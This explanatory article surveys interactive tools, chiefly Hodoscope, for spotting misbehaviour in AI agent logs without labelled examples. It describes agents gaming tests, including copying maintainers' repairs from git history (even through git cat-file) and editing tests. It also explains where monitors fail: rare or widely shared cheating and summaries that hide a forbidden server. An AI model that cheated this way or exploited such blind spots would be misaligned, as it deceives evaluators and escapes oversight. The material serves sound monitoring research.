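# How human analysts use interactive displays to find abnormal AI agent behaviour without labelled examples

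## Agent logs, unknown misbehaviour and missing labels

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works on a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Developers use agents for tasks such as repairing software, and researchers run them in large numbers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Nobody watches each step as it happens, so people have to examine the record afterwards to find out what an agent did.

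Some AI agents get the required result in unacceptable ways, such as editing a test they had to pass or copying an answer they had to work out. Nobody can list all of these ways in advance. One response is to turn the agents' logs into an interactive display, where a human analyst looks for unusual behaviour and decides whether it is acceptable. Often there is no other label to check the analyst's decision against, which makes it hard to tell how well the method works.

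### What a log contains

A log is the stored record of agents' inputs, actions, reasoning and outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, includes in this record the instructions given to the model, its responses and tool calls, whatever the environment returns (command output, error messages), and metadata such as timestamps and token counts. A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent's run on one task, and a log usually holds many trajectories. An action is a single step together with the response it received.

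In this invented trajectory, the task is to repair a library that misreads two-digit years in dates. The project uses git, a program that keeps every saved change to the code.

1. The agent lists the files in the project.
2. It opens the source file of the date parser and reads 80 lines.
3. It runs the tests. One of 212 fails.
4. It runs `git log --all`, which prints the history of saved changes. One entry, later than the bug report, has the title "Fix two-digit years".
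5. It runs `git show` on that entry and gets the exact lines that the maintainers changed.
6. It makes the same change and runs the tests again. All 212 pass.

All of this looks like competent work. Actions 4 and 5 are good practice if the aim was to get the library working, but they amount to copying the answer if the aim was to find out whether the agent can devise a repair by itself. The log may not show which aim applied, or what the agent's motive was. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared logging methods in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that most keep the inputs and outputs of each operation, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions it was acting under. An analyst therefore often has to infer why the agent acted as it did.

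### Why nobody has labelled the actions

Misbehaviour is behaviour that breaks the task's intent or rules. Agent logs do not include ground truth, which is the correct answer about whether an action was misbehaviour, established independently of the method under test. With ground truth for a few thousand actions, analysts could train a detector, or at least measure how well one works.

Labels are missing partly because they take a lot of work to collect. In *Hodoscope*, which presents a display of the same name for comparing groups of agents' actions, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used simple matching rules to count clear-cut misbehaviour in three logs. In one log, 297 of 26,375 actions matched, or 1.1%. At that rate, an annotator reading at random would get through roughly 8,900 actions to collect 100 examples. The other two logs had 3.3% and 17.3%, so misbehaviour is not always rare.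 But all three logs came from groups of runs already known to contain misbehaviour, and the share could easily be lower in a log picked without that knowledge.

Rules can quickly select trajectories for review, but they are weak evidence of misbehaviour. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes deliberately over-inclusive rules that flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories for possible cheating. A language model reviewed the flags using the reference solution and confirmed only 31. Some of the false alarms came from ordinary debugging with git and from adding regression tests, which programmers want agents to do. The same command can be innocent in one task and cheating in another, so a label applies to an action only within its task, and labels from one benchmark may not apply to another.

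Labels also go out of date. Zhong and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which observed that powerful models from OpenAI's o3 onwards cheated in much more sophisticated ways than weaker ones had. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes coding models that typically begin honestly, then turn to the project's history when the honest attempt stalls. If the usual pointers into that history are missing, they extract the changes from git's underlying storage. A rule that searches for `git log` could miss that last step. Some failures may not appear in any test log. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that there are "unknown unknowns" that arise only once a model meets the full range of real use.

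Labelled collections exist, but many contain constructed cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents generated trajectories with various kinds of reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task. Three software engineers checked the trajectories and accepted about 81%, rejecting more in the more subjective categories. This left 517 trajectories, 249 of them benign. A collection like this can be used to score a detector, but only on the kinds of cheating its makers had thought of.

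### Unusual, wrong and unsuccessful

An anomaly is behaviour that differs from a stated comparison, whether or not it does any harm. The comparison has to be stated because the same action can be odd across all models and routine for one of them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Analytics of Anomalous User Behaviors*, a survey of displays for spotting odd behaviour by people, accept that nobody can clearly define the boundary between normal and abnormal data. Misbehaviour is a separate matter again, so there are four combinations:

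| | Acceptable | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | One agent debugs by printing values where the others use a debugger | One agent rewrites the failing test so that it passes |
| **Common** | Every agent runs the tests before it submits | Every agent copies the repair from the project's history |

The bottom right cell is the difficult case for any method that looks for unusual behaviour. If all the agents copy the repair, comparing them with each other reveals nothing, and the analyst needs another comparison, such as the same agents on a task where the history doesn't contain an answer.

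Failure means that the agent did not achieve the task, which is different from misbehaviour and from abnormality. The agent in the invented trajectory succeeded according to its score, but it misbehaved if it was sitting a test. An honest agent can fail because it runs out of time. A failure can also look normal. As *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out, an agent that leaves out a necessary step still produces ordinary text and tool use, so a detector that looks for loops or other strange patterns has little to detect.

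### Detectors that need a description

Most monitoring of agents starts from a description of what to look for, the simplest being a list of words. To find runs in which an agent had refused to carry out a cybersecurity exercise, Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because models word their refusals in varied ways that also differ between generations. A classifier can learn from examples instead, but it needs labels, which are missing here.

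The more flexible option is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable. Judges use context that a word search ignores, but they are not always as accurate beyond the data used to tune them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 annotated samples and found a consistent trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms.

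Judges also tend to be built only after someone has found the misbehaviour they are meant to detect. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how all four agent benchmarks the developers used were open to cheating, through leaked git history or web searches for the solutions. After discovering this, the developers removed the leaked history and built a judge to detect "these specific cheating strategies".

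Unsupervised monitoring concerns that earlier step. Zhong and colleagues use the term for showing a person candidate behaviours without first specifying what counts as misbehaviour. It is analogous to unsupervised learning, in which a program finds structure in unlabelled data. The system does not predict whether an action is wrong. Zhong and colleagues contrast this approach with Docent, a tool that turns an investigator's question into a search across transcripts, and Inspect Scout, which scans logs for predefined problems. Both are designed for investigators who already have something in mind.

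Analysts can do all of this without a display. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on websites, one researcher read some of the trajectories without a predefined scheme, noted where the agent had departed from the user's request, and drew up a codebook from the notes. The same researcher then annotated all 200 trajectories, and a second reviewed the annotations. The team tested each recurring behaviour in a controlled experiment before reporting it as a failure mode, which is more than most exploratory work does. But annotating every trajectory by hand would be impractical with 20,000 of them. Sheahan automates the search for unspecified misbehaviour by using a reasoning model to look for signs of it in users' responses. That seems promising for agents that interact with users, but an agent working through a benchmark alone produces no user responses to examine.

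### The judge and the git history

Zhong and colleagues motivate their work with a real case similar to the invented trajectory. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair a reported fault in a real software project. The initial evaluation of one coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, used outdated copies of the test environment, in which the project's history included the correct repair, made after the fault was reported. In some runs the agent used `git log` to find it.

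The authors gave one such action, word for word, to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and asked it to evaluate the behaviour for suspicious or problematic patterns. The model rated the action as not suspicious and described it as "a routine investigation step". The authors then prompted the same model again, this time explaining the exploit, in which some agents fetch the correct patch with `git log` instead of solving the problem. With that description, the model flagged the action.

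This is thin evidence about LLM judges in general, because it covers one action and one judge, and the second prompt almost contains the verdict. The first answer was also reasonable enough. Reading the history is normal debugging, and nothing in the command shows that this history contained the answer. A person who saw the same line without background would probably have let it pass. The judge lacked a fact about the environment. Someone has to discover such facts before any judge, however capable, can use them, and this is a better argument for unsupervised monitoring than the claim that judges are weak.

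Zhong and colleagues say they do not expect judges to remain unreliable. In a later experiment on a different benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini separated cheating from honest runs with an AUC of 0.967 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the prompt stated that modifying tests is never acceptable. The git exploit is also well documented now, so a newer judge might catch it unprompted. That would be weak evidence that the judge could catch an exploit nobody has documented yet.

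### Displays for finding odd behaviour

Visual analytics combines automatic data analysis with interactive displays that a person explores and adjusts. The computer counts, groups and plots the data, while the person contributes knowledge that is not in it, such as whether a bank customer has a good reason to send money abroad every Friday.

Analysts used interactive displays to find abnormal behaviour long before language-model agents existed. A survey by Shi and colleagues draws on more than 150 papers about anomalous behaviour in communication, travel, computer networks and financial transactions. One of the earliest network displays it covers, by Erbacher and colleagues, drew the connections to a monitored system as lines around a central point and coloured the suspicious ones red. TeCFlow mapped the e-mails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, to show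 who had acted as leaders and gatekeepers in the fraud. For bank transfers, WireVis grouped accounts by the keywords in their transactions, and EVA compared each new transaction with a profile of the customer's past ones and highlighted it if its anomaly score passed a threshold.

In the survey's most instructive case, Echeverria and colleagues noticed by accident that the map positions of some tweets stopped at sharp lines of latitude and longitude, though people are not distributed that way. The accounts were bots tweeting text from *Star Wars* novels. A basic text classifier was then enough to retrieve the botnet, but no one would have thought to train it beforehand.

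An analyst steers a display by changing what it compares, shows or ranks, which leaves the record of the agent's run unchanged. Writers on agents also use "steering" to mean redirecting the agent itself. With AGDebugger, for example, a developer can go back to a checkpoint in a run, edit a message between agents and let them continue from there. Wang and colleagues observe that this creates an alternative continuation rather than a history of what originally happened.

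Interactive displays are still a minor part of research on agent logs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, nine of which detect anomalies in how agents carry out their tasks. All nine use automatic methods. Eight rely mainly on a model to judge the behaviour, and the ninth detects agents stuck in loops by combining repetition in the sequence of calls with similarity of content. Wang and colleagues put interactive displays in other categories. They class AgentLens and Agent Trajectory Explorer as ways of organising logs, and XAgen, which combines an interactive view of the workflow with human feedback, as support for diagnosing failures that somebody has already observed. They mention Hodoscope only in a list of open-source tools.

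The count partly reflects the search method. The keywords included "anomaly detection" but nothing about visualisation, and papers that only introduce a tool were excluded. Practitioners may well look at logs more than the count suggests. Dubois and colleagues tell researchers to explore transcripts by hand before building any detector, and complain that people tend to rush or skip this step. They also say that exploration alone cannot establish rigorous evidence, and ask for statistical analysis across transcripts before anyone draws conclusions from it.

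## How agent actions become a display that can be compared

Most actions in an agent log are routine, such as opening files, searching code and running tests, so someone who reads the log from the top will spend nearly all of their time on them. Hodoscope, the display that Zhong and colleagues built, draws every action as a point on a map, with similar actions close together. It colours the areas where actions from one group of runs are more common than actions from the others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions. The analyst clicks on points in the coloured areas and reads what the agent did.

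Getting from the log to the map takes several steps, and some of them discard information that the analyst might have wanted.

### From log entries to summaries

Hodoscope splits every trajectory into actions and sends each action separately to a language model (GPT-5.2 by default), which writes two lines of about ten words each. One line describes what the agent did, and the other, which begins with "For", gives the model's guess at why. For one log of 11,855 actions, this step and the next cost about US$35 in total.

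Summarising an action is meant to remove its subject matter. Two actions on Django, a web framework, share a lot of vocabulary even if one reads a file and the other deletes it, so a program that compared the raw text might sort the actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing. The prompt requires the model to leave out the names of libraries, files, classes and functions, not to repeat the contents of successful output, and to mention the failure when it summarises a failed action. One example in the prompt is a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a Django file. The prompt gives "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic" as a good summary, and a version that mentions registry code and cache clearing as a bad one.

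Zhong and colleagues tuned this prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating. They revised it until actions they considered alike had similar summaries, even when the actions came from different projects. This seems sensible, but the map therefore partly reflects their view of which actions are alike.

### From summaries to a map

An embedding model then converts each summary into a vector, a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The default model produces 3,072 numbers per summary. People can't view a space with that many dimensions, so Hodoscope projects the vectors onto two dimensions.

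For this it uses t-SNE, a popular method that aims to keep each point's neighbours nearby and cares much less about larger distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. For each point *i*, the program divides up a total of 1 among all the other points, giving larger shares to closer ones:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

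Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points *i* and *j*, and $\sigma_i$ controls how far the neighbourhood of *i* reaches. Suppose there are only two other points, at distances 1 and 3 from *i*, and $\sigma_i$ is 1. The exponentials are 0.607 and 0.011, so the nearer point gets 98% of the total and the farther one gets 2%.

The user chooses a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program finds the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that many. $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The program then places all the points on the plane and calculates similar shares from their positions there, using a curve that falls off more slowly with distance. It moves the points until the two sets of shares match as closely as it can get them.

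A very large group could dominate the layout, because most points would have neighbours from that group. Hodoscope therefore copies the actions in the smaller groups until every group is as large as the largest, and shifts the copies slightly so that no two coincide. In one comparison, the groups had 6,966 and 26,375 actions, so each action in the smaller group appeared almost four times on average. Hodoscope removes the copies once the layout is finished, but until then an action's closest neighbours are its own copies, which could weaken its ties to similar actions in other groups.

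### Colouring the differences

Hodoscope next estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on every point, adds up the hills and divides by the number of points. This division makes a group of 7,000 actions comparable with a group of 26,000, because each density reflects a share of the group's actions, not a count. The width of the hills depends on the spread and number of points, and 32 times as many points makes the hills half as wide.

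The density difference for group *g* at a point *p* is the density of *g* there minus the mean density of the other groups:

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

*K* is the number of groups and $\hat{f}_g$ is the estimated density of group *g*. Suppose three models have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The mean of the second and third is 0.02, so the difference for the first model is 0.06. The differences for the other two are −0.045 and −0.015. Hodoscope colours positive values red and negative values blue, so the area is red when the analyst selects the first model and blue when they select either of the others. The values for all the groups at a point add up to zero, so an area can turn blue for one model simply because another model is unusually active there.

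The formula subtracts densities instead of dividing them, so it highlights differences in common behaviour more than differences in rare behaviour. If one group has a density of 0.004 where the others have none, the difference is only 0.004. A routine activity with a density of 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the others has a difference of 0.02 and gets a much stronger colour, although the first contrast is probably more interesting.

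The formula also counts actions without regard to which runs they came from, so one agent that got stuck and repeated a command 300 times has the same effect as 300 agents that each ran it once. Zhong and colleagues describe the colours as a guide for the analyst's attention, not a statistical test, and the map doesn't show whether a red area would reappear in new runs.

### A suggested reading order

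Some analysts may want a list instead of a map. Hodoscope can rank a group's actions for review using density-weighted farthest-point sampling. Ordinary farthest-point sampling keeps picking whichever point is farthest from everything picked so far, so a short list covers the whole map. Hodoscope multiplies that distance by a weight, which is larger where the group is over-represented:

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

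*S* is the set of actions already chosen, and $x_i$ is the position of action *i* after both axes are rescaled to the same spread. According to the paper's Appendix C, the weight *w* maps positive density differences onto the range from 0.1 to 1 and negative ones onto the range from 0 to 0.1. The program picks the first action by weight alone, since there are no chosen actions yet to measure distance from.

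Say that the largest density difference in the group is 0.06, and that the program has already picked the action that has it. Two candidates are left:

- Action A is in the same cluster as the first pick. Its density difference is 0.04 and its distance from the first pick is 0.5. Its weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.04 / 0.06) = 0.7, so its score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- Action B is in a different part of the map. Its density difference is 0.02 and its distance is 1.2. Its weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.02 / 0.06) = 0.4, so its score is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48.

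The program picks B. It is less distinctive than A, but the analyst already has an example from A's cluster.

Actions in blue areas come much later. If the lowest density difference in the group is −0.04, an action at −0.01 has a weight of 0.075, and it would have to be more than 6.4 units away to beat B. One unit is the standard deviation of the map, so hardly any action will be that far out. (The main text of the paper calls 0.1 a "floor", which is slightly misleading, because in the appendix the weights of negative differences fall below it, down to zero.)

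In the tool's documentation, Zhong and colleagues suggest the ranked list mainly for scripts and automated pipelines, and say they find the interactive map more effective for people.

### What the comparison assumes

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare. With only one, it can still rank actions by how densely other actions cluster around them, but this directs the analyst to what the agent does most often, which is usually uninteresting.

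It also works best when some groups misbehave more than others. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is often true, because a powerful model may cheat in ways that a weaker one does not, and a loophole in one benchmark will only affect behaviour on that benchmark. I expect this to hold more for new kinds of cheating than for old ones, since models from different developers could all eventually learn the same trick.

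If every group misbehaves in the same way and at the same rate, the map's colours don't show it. Suppose three models all copy answers from the project's history, and each has a density of 0.05 in that part of the map. The difference is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for all three, so the area has no colour. The analyst can still see a cluster there, but has no more reason to click on it than on the cluster for running tests.

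Partial sharing weakens the signal by an amount that follows from the formula. If *m* of the *K* groups have density *d* at a point and the rest have none, the difference for each of the *m* groups is

$$d \cdot \frac{K - m}{K - 1}$$

If 5 of 15 models share the misbehaviour, 71% of the signal is left. If 14 share it, only 7% is left, but the one honest model then has a difference of −*d*, so the area is strongly blue when the analyst selects that model. An analyst who checks the blue areas could therefore find the problem. The ranked list would not help, because it contains only the selected group's own actions, and the honest model has none in that area.

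Misbehaviour in a single run is also hard to see. Suppose two models each complete 250 runs of 40 actions, or 10,000 actions per model, and in one run an agent takes three actions to delete an audit log. Those three actions are 0.03% of that model's total. If file searches make up 8% of the same model's actions and 7% of the other's, that harmless difference of one percentage point is about 33 times as large. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour this rare may not form a visible cluster.

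### What summarising leaves out

Sometimes a forbidden action differs from a permitted one only by a name. For example, an agent might be allowed to download data from only one server but use another. A summary that follows the prompt would be something like "Sent a request to a web service / For retrieving data", which also describes a permitted download. The two actions end up in the same place on the map, and the analyst sees nothing unusual.

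The trajectory about two-digit years, where the agent finds the maintainers' repair in the project's history, is a more favourable case. The summary of the `git show` command would probably omit that the saved change was later than the bug report, because the date is in the command's output, which the summarising model is told not to repeat. But looking through old changes is a distinct kind of action. If one model does it much more than the others, that area of the display turns red whether or not any summary mentions cheating. The summaries only have to keep the relevant actions together and separate from most of the harmless ones.

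Edits to tests also suit summarising, because "test file" is a type of file and not a name. The model can therefore include it in a summary, and does so in the examples that Zhong and colleagues publish. Summarising sped up the search for misbehaviour in all three of their logs, but they counted only use of the git history and edits to test files as misbehaviour. Their results therefore provide little evidence about cases like the unapproved server.

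The guess at the agent's motive is also weak because the model is given only one action at a time. If the agent reads a repair and then types it in, the summary of the second action will describe an ordinary edit to a source file, "For" fixing a bug. The copying is apparent only when the two actions are read together. The model might also tend towards innocent explanations, like the judge that treated `git log` as routine.

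Hodoscope keeps the raw text of every action, and the analyst can read it by clicking on the action's point. So the analyst can recover the missing details, as long as something else on the map gives them a reason to click.

### What the projection distorts

Distances on a t-SNE map can be misleading. In the earlier example, the neighbours were at distances 1 and 3. Adding 100 to both squared distances changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, but the shares stay at 98% and 2%, because the extra factor of $\exp(-100/2\sigma_i^2)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. So t-SNE treats the second neighbour the same way whether it is three times as far away as the first or only 4% farther away.

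Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that for any dataset with clear clusters, there is another with clusters as weakly separated as one likes and exactly the same t-SNE maps. A wide gap between two clusters on the map therefore doesn't show that their summaries are very different. They add that t-SNE is least stable when the distances between points are nearly equal, as they are in many high-dimensional datasets.

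Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to how crowded each region is, a tight cluster and a loose one can cover similar areas on the map. This distortion affects Hodoscope's density estimates, which it computes from the map rather than the original vectors. All groups at a given spot are stretched together, so it should usually still be clear which group is over-represented there. Comparing the strength of the red between two places is less reliable.

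t-SNE does worse with outliers. Every point has to divide a total similarity of 1 among its neighbours, so even an action that resembles nothing else in the log ends up fairly close to something. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, no finished t-SNE map can separate a point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point was originally. In their experiments, the separation was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary transactions. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the straight lines along which they vary most, kept them mostly apart. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers.

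This criticism is less damaging to Hodoscope than it sounds, because Hodoscope is mainly meant to find habits that one group repeats many times, and these form clusters. Earlier work cited by Bergam and colleagues proves that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and well separated in the original data. The criticism applies fully to misbehaviour in a single run, which may end up in the middle of an ordinary cluster.

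Zhong and colleagues compared t-SNE with PCA and three newer methods, and chose t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. A method that exaggerates the gaps between clusters would also make them easier to interpret, so this isn't evidence that t-SNE is accurate. Hodoscope can draw the map with any of the five methods, so an analyst can check whether a suspicious cluster also appears with PCA. Agreement with UMAP, one of the newer methods, would be less reassuring, because Bergam and colleagues found similar problems with it in preliminary experiments.

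### Displays that keep the order of events

Hodoscope's map doesn't show what happened before or after an action. The six actions of the two-digit-years trajectory would be six separate points, most of them in different clusters. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) and *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe displays that link actions together.

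| Display | What it draws | Anomalies it can make visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | Actions from many runs, with similar ones close together | A kind of action that one group takes more often than the others |
| Graphectory Viewer | The actions of one run, in order and coloured by phase | Loops, backtracking, a repair that the agent never tested |
| AgentTrails | Tool calls and the data that pass between them, merged across runs | A source of data or a sequence of steps that few runs share |
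| Atlas | The choices an agent made in one run | A promising option that the agent dropped, or a bad reason for dropping it |

*Graphectory Viewer* is for agents that repair software. Fixed rules label each action as localisation (finding the fault), patching, validation or general. The label depends on context, so running the tests counts as localisation before an edit and as validation after one. The program draws actions as nodes in a graph and reuses a node when the agent repeats an action, so a loop in the agent's behaviour appears as a loop in the graph. *Graphectory Viewer* builds on *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which defines the graph and includes a second type of link for movement around the project, such as from a directory to a file inside it.

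Across 3,973 runs, Jyu and colleagues report an average of 35,664 lines per log but only about 35 nodes per graph. They often saw agents repeat the same searches or tests on difficult tasks without moving on. To compare runs, the tool also draws a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how many runs went from one phase to the next.

None of this would expose the agent that copied the two-digit-years repair. It looked around, made an edit and ran the tests, just as an agent making a good repair would. The rules would presumably label `git show` as localisation, and the Sankey diagram would put the run in the same bands as an honest one. Loops and skipped tests are signs that an agent is struggling or careless, but an agent that cheats can work efficiently and show neither.

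AgentTrails has a better chance because it builds a provenance graph, which records what each tool call produced and which later calls used it. Logs rarely contain this information, so the program reconstructs it. If a later call contains a file name, web address or other identifier from an earlier response, the program links the two. Shared values and search terms are weaker evidence, so the program stores them as candidate links. A language model then proposes changes to the graph, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and follow the order of events. The analyst can tell which links came from exact matches and which came from the model.

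In the two-digit-years trajectory, the agent's edit contains lines that `git show` had just returned. AgentTrails could link the two, and the analyst would see that the answer used in the repair came from the project's history. But this would be one of the weaker, text-based links, whose accuracy is not yet clear. Wu and colleagues have annotated 234 correct links in 10 trajectories by hand and call their preliminary results promising, but give no figures.

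AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs. It groups tool calls with similar tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, turns each group into a single node, and counts how many runs include each node and link. In a demonstration with three runs of a gene-analysis task, the run with the best score followed a direct path from the data to the result, while the other two followed less direct paths.

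Unlike Hodoscope, this method needs no second group, and an action that occurs in one run out of ten appears as a branch with a support of one. But agents vary a lot from run to run, so many harmless branches will also have a support of one. Wu and colleagues have not tested the method on large collections. It also has the same difficulty with common misbehaviour, because if nine runs out of ten copy the repair, the honest run is the one that looks abnormal.

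Atlas is for research agents that work unattended for an hour or more. It shows each run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and one node for each turn. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and why. The 28 runs in the user study averaged 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out options. The ordinary log contains the same options, but participants often struggled to find them in its long narration. The tree makes them easier to see, so an analyst could notice, for instance, that an agent had dropped the hypothesis most likely to contradict its conclusion.

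The tree relies on the agent's own notes, however. The agent is instructed to list its deferred and rejected options in a fixed format, and in some phases to give two or three deferred options each time, so the number of branches partly reflects the instructions. The notes can still be more informative than the agent's summary. Suh and colleagues report that one person who tried Atlas for a week had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. The agent had recorded that failure, but an analyst would have to search the full transcript to find a shortcut that an agent left out of its notes.

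## How analysts steer the display and how their judgements are recorded

An analyst can steer a display by switching to a different group, reordering the list of actions to read, or retraining the program that selects them. Larger changes save more reading but let one wrong verdict affect more of what the analyst sees afterwards.

Suppose an analyst has logs of an older and a newer model attempting the same 200 software repairs. Each model took 8,000 actions. Some of the projects' histories contain the maintainers' repairs, as in the two-digit-years task, but the analyst doesn't know this yet.

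### Changing the view

The analyst opens the log in Hodoscope and selects the newer model. One red area is full of summaries like "Viewed the contents of an earlier change / For understanding how the code evolved". She clicks on a point, and a panel shows its trajectory and turn number, its density difference, its place in the suggested reading order, and the raw text, which is a `git show` command that printed a fix made after the bug report. She then searches for "git show", and Hodoscope highlights 70 matching actions across the map. Fifteen are from the older model, so it does this too, which she could not tell from the red area.

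She can undo all of this, and a colleague who opens the same file will see the same map. But her verdict exists only in her notes, because Zhong and colleagues describe no way for a verdict to change the map or the reading order. Her search also matches only the words she typed, so it would miss an agent that got the same repair with `git cat-file`.

Analysts change more by choosing which data the program uses for comparison than by searching. *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) describes DAART, a system for guarding military bases that has filters called "scopes". Each scope limits the program to certain sensors and conditions, and the program builds its baseline of normal activity from that data alone. The equivalent for AI agents would be to compare database repairs only with other database repairs.

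### Changing the order

Two parameters control Hodoscope's suggested reading order. The first, normally set to 1, is an exponent on the distance in the score. In the earlier example, action B came before action A because B was farther from the first pick. With an exponent of 0, distance no longer matters, and A comes first because its weight is higher (0.7 versus 0.4). Analysts can therefore use a low exponent to collect more examples of something they have already found, and a high one to find something else.

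The second parameter is the weight of 0.1 that separates over-represented actions from under-represented ones. If it were raised to 0.5, the blue-area action from the same example would have a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.075, so actions in the blue areas would come up sooner.

DAART has a simpler control. It gives each observation a strangeness score, and the operator can move the threshold above which the program raises an alert.

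Reordering removes nothing from the log, but no analyst will read down to position 5,000, so an action that drops that far is effectively hidden.

### Changing the detector

Now suppose the display includes a detector that learns from the analyst. She labels 12 of the `git show` actions as copying and 20 other actions as acceptable. The detector trains on these labels and flags 130 more actions as copying. It is wrong about roughly 40 of them, in which an agent looked up an old change to find out why a line of code existed. She corrects ten of these errors and the detector trains again. After a few rounds, it can check next month's log without her.

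Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, reviewed 90 visual analytics systems in which people and software share the initiative. They found that the software adapts its own workings only sporadically and leaves most of the adapting to the person.

### What a verdict keeps and loses

A program usually receives only part of an analyst's judgement. The full judgement might be: "This is copying, because the change is later than the bug report and the agent used it, but I'm unsure about the two runs where the agent had already found the fault."

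| What the analyst provides | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A label on one action | The verdict, and the exact action it applies to | The reason, and how far the verdict extends |
| A label on a cluster | A verdict on many actions at once | The exceptions inside the cluster |
| A written rule | Conditions that a program can check | Anything the log has no field for |
| A correction to an explanation | That the program used the wrong evidence | Often, what the right evidence would have been |
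| A written rubric | Reasons and exceptions in ordinary language | Consistency, because a model has to interpret the words |

In DAART, the operator either rejects an alert as "Not a threat" or assigns the threat a class, such as smoke bomb. The classes help to distinguish different kinds of misbehaviour, but the operator can't record the reason for their judgement.

Analysts' doubts usually go unrecorded as well. Of these formats, only the rubric has an obvious place for them, and even there the analyst has to remember to write them down. An "unsure" button and a box for the reason would be easy to add and would help anyone who later had to check the labels.

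### How verdicts reach the detector

The most cautious design leaves the original detector unchanged. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with ALARM, a tool for investigating bank fraud. An unsupervised detector flags unusual transactions, and ALARM groups them by the features that made them stand out. The analyst inspects each cluster to check whether it is fraud. If it is, she writes a rule to catch similar transactions, either from scratch or by editing one that ALARM suggests. The rule goes into a database used to screen new transactions.

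ALARM gives each rule two scores. Coverage is the share of the anomalies in the cluster that match the rule, and purity is the share of normal transactions that don't match it. Purity can be misleading when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the analyst of the agent log has confirmed 40 cases of copying, and her rule matches 36 of them along with 80 of the other 15,960 actions. Coverage is 90% and purity is 99.5%, but only 36 of the 116 matches (31%) are copying. A tool for agent logs should also show this last percentage, the rule's precision.

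Three fraud analysts from the bank Capital One tried ALARM. In one task they wrote rules for a simulated cluster of fraud, without suggestions from the program. All three looked at the same labelled cases and used the account balance, which was the crucial condition in the hidden correct rule. But they added different conditions and ended up with different trade-offs between coverage and purity.

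The analysts also wanted to join conditions with "or", and to split and merge the clusters themselves. Both features would matter when analysing agents. For example, an agent can copy a repair from the project's history or from a newer release of the same library, and a rule that joins its conditions only with "and" is unlikely to cover both cases.

*VIAL-AD* (Theissler, Kraft and colleagues, 2020) replaces its detector in stages as the user labels data. It starts with an unsupervised method that compares how densely packed the data are around each point and around that point's neighbours. The user confirms or overrules the method's suggestions, and can adjust its settings or mark a whole region as normal or anomalous. The program sets aside the confirmed anomalies and trains a second model on the remaining data, so that this model learns only what normal data look like. Once the user has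 collected enough anomalies, a third model learns to distinguish normal from anomalous data.

This is a sensible path from no labels to many, but Theissler and colleagues raise several problems with it. The three models make different assumptions about what an anomaly is, so suggestions can change abruptly from one stage to the next. Users may overlook anomalies because they are rare, or may label too many points as anomalous. Users may also adjust labels to make the model's accuracy look good instead of applying what they know about the data, a problem called "manual overfitting". Theissler and colleagues suggest blind test sets, each used only once if possible. They built a prototype but had not yet run a user study.

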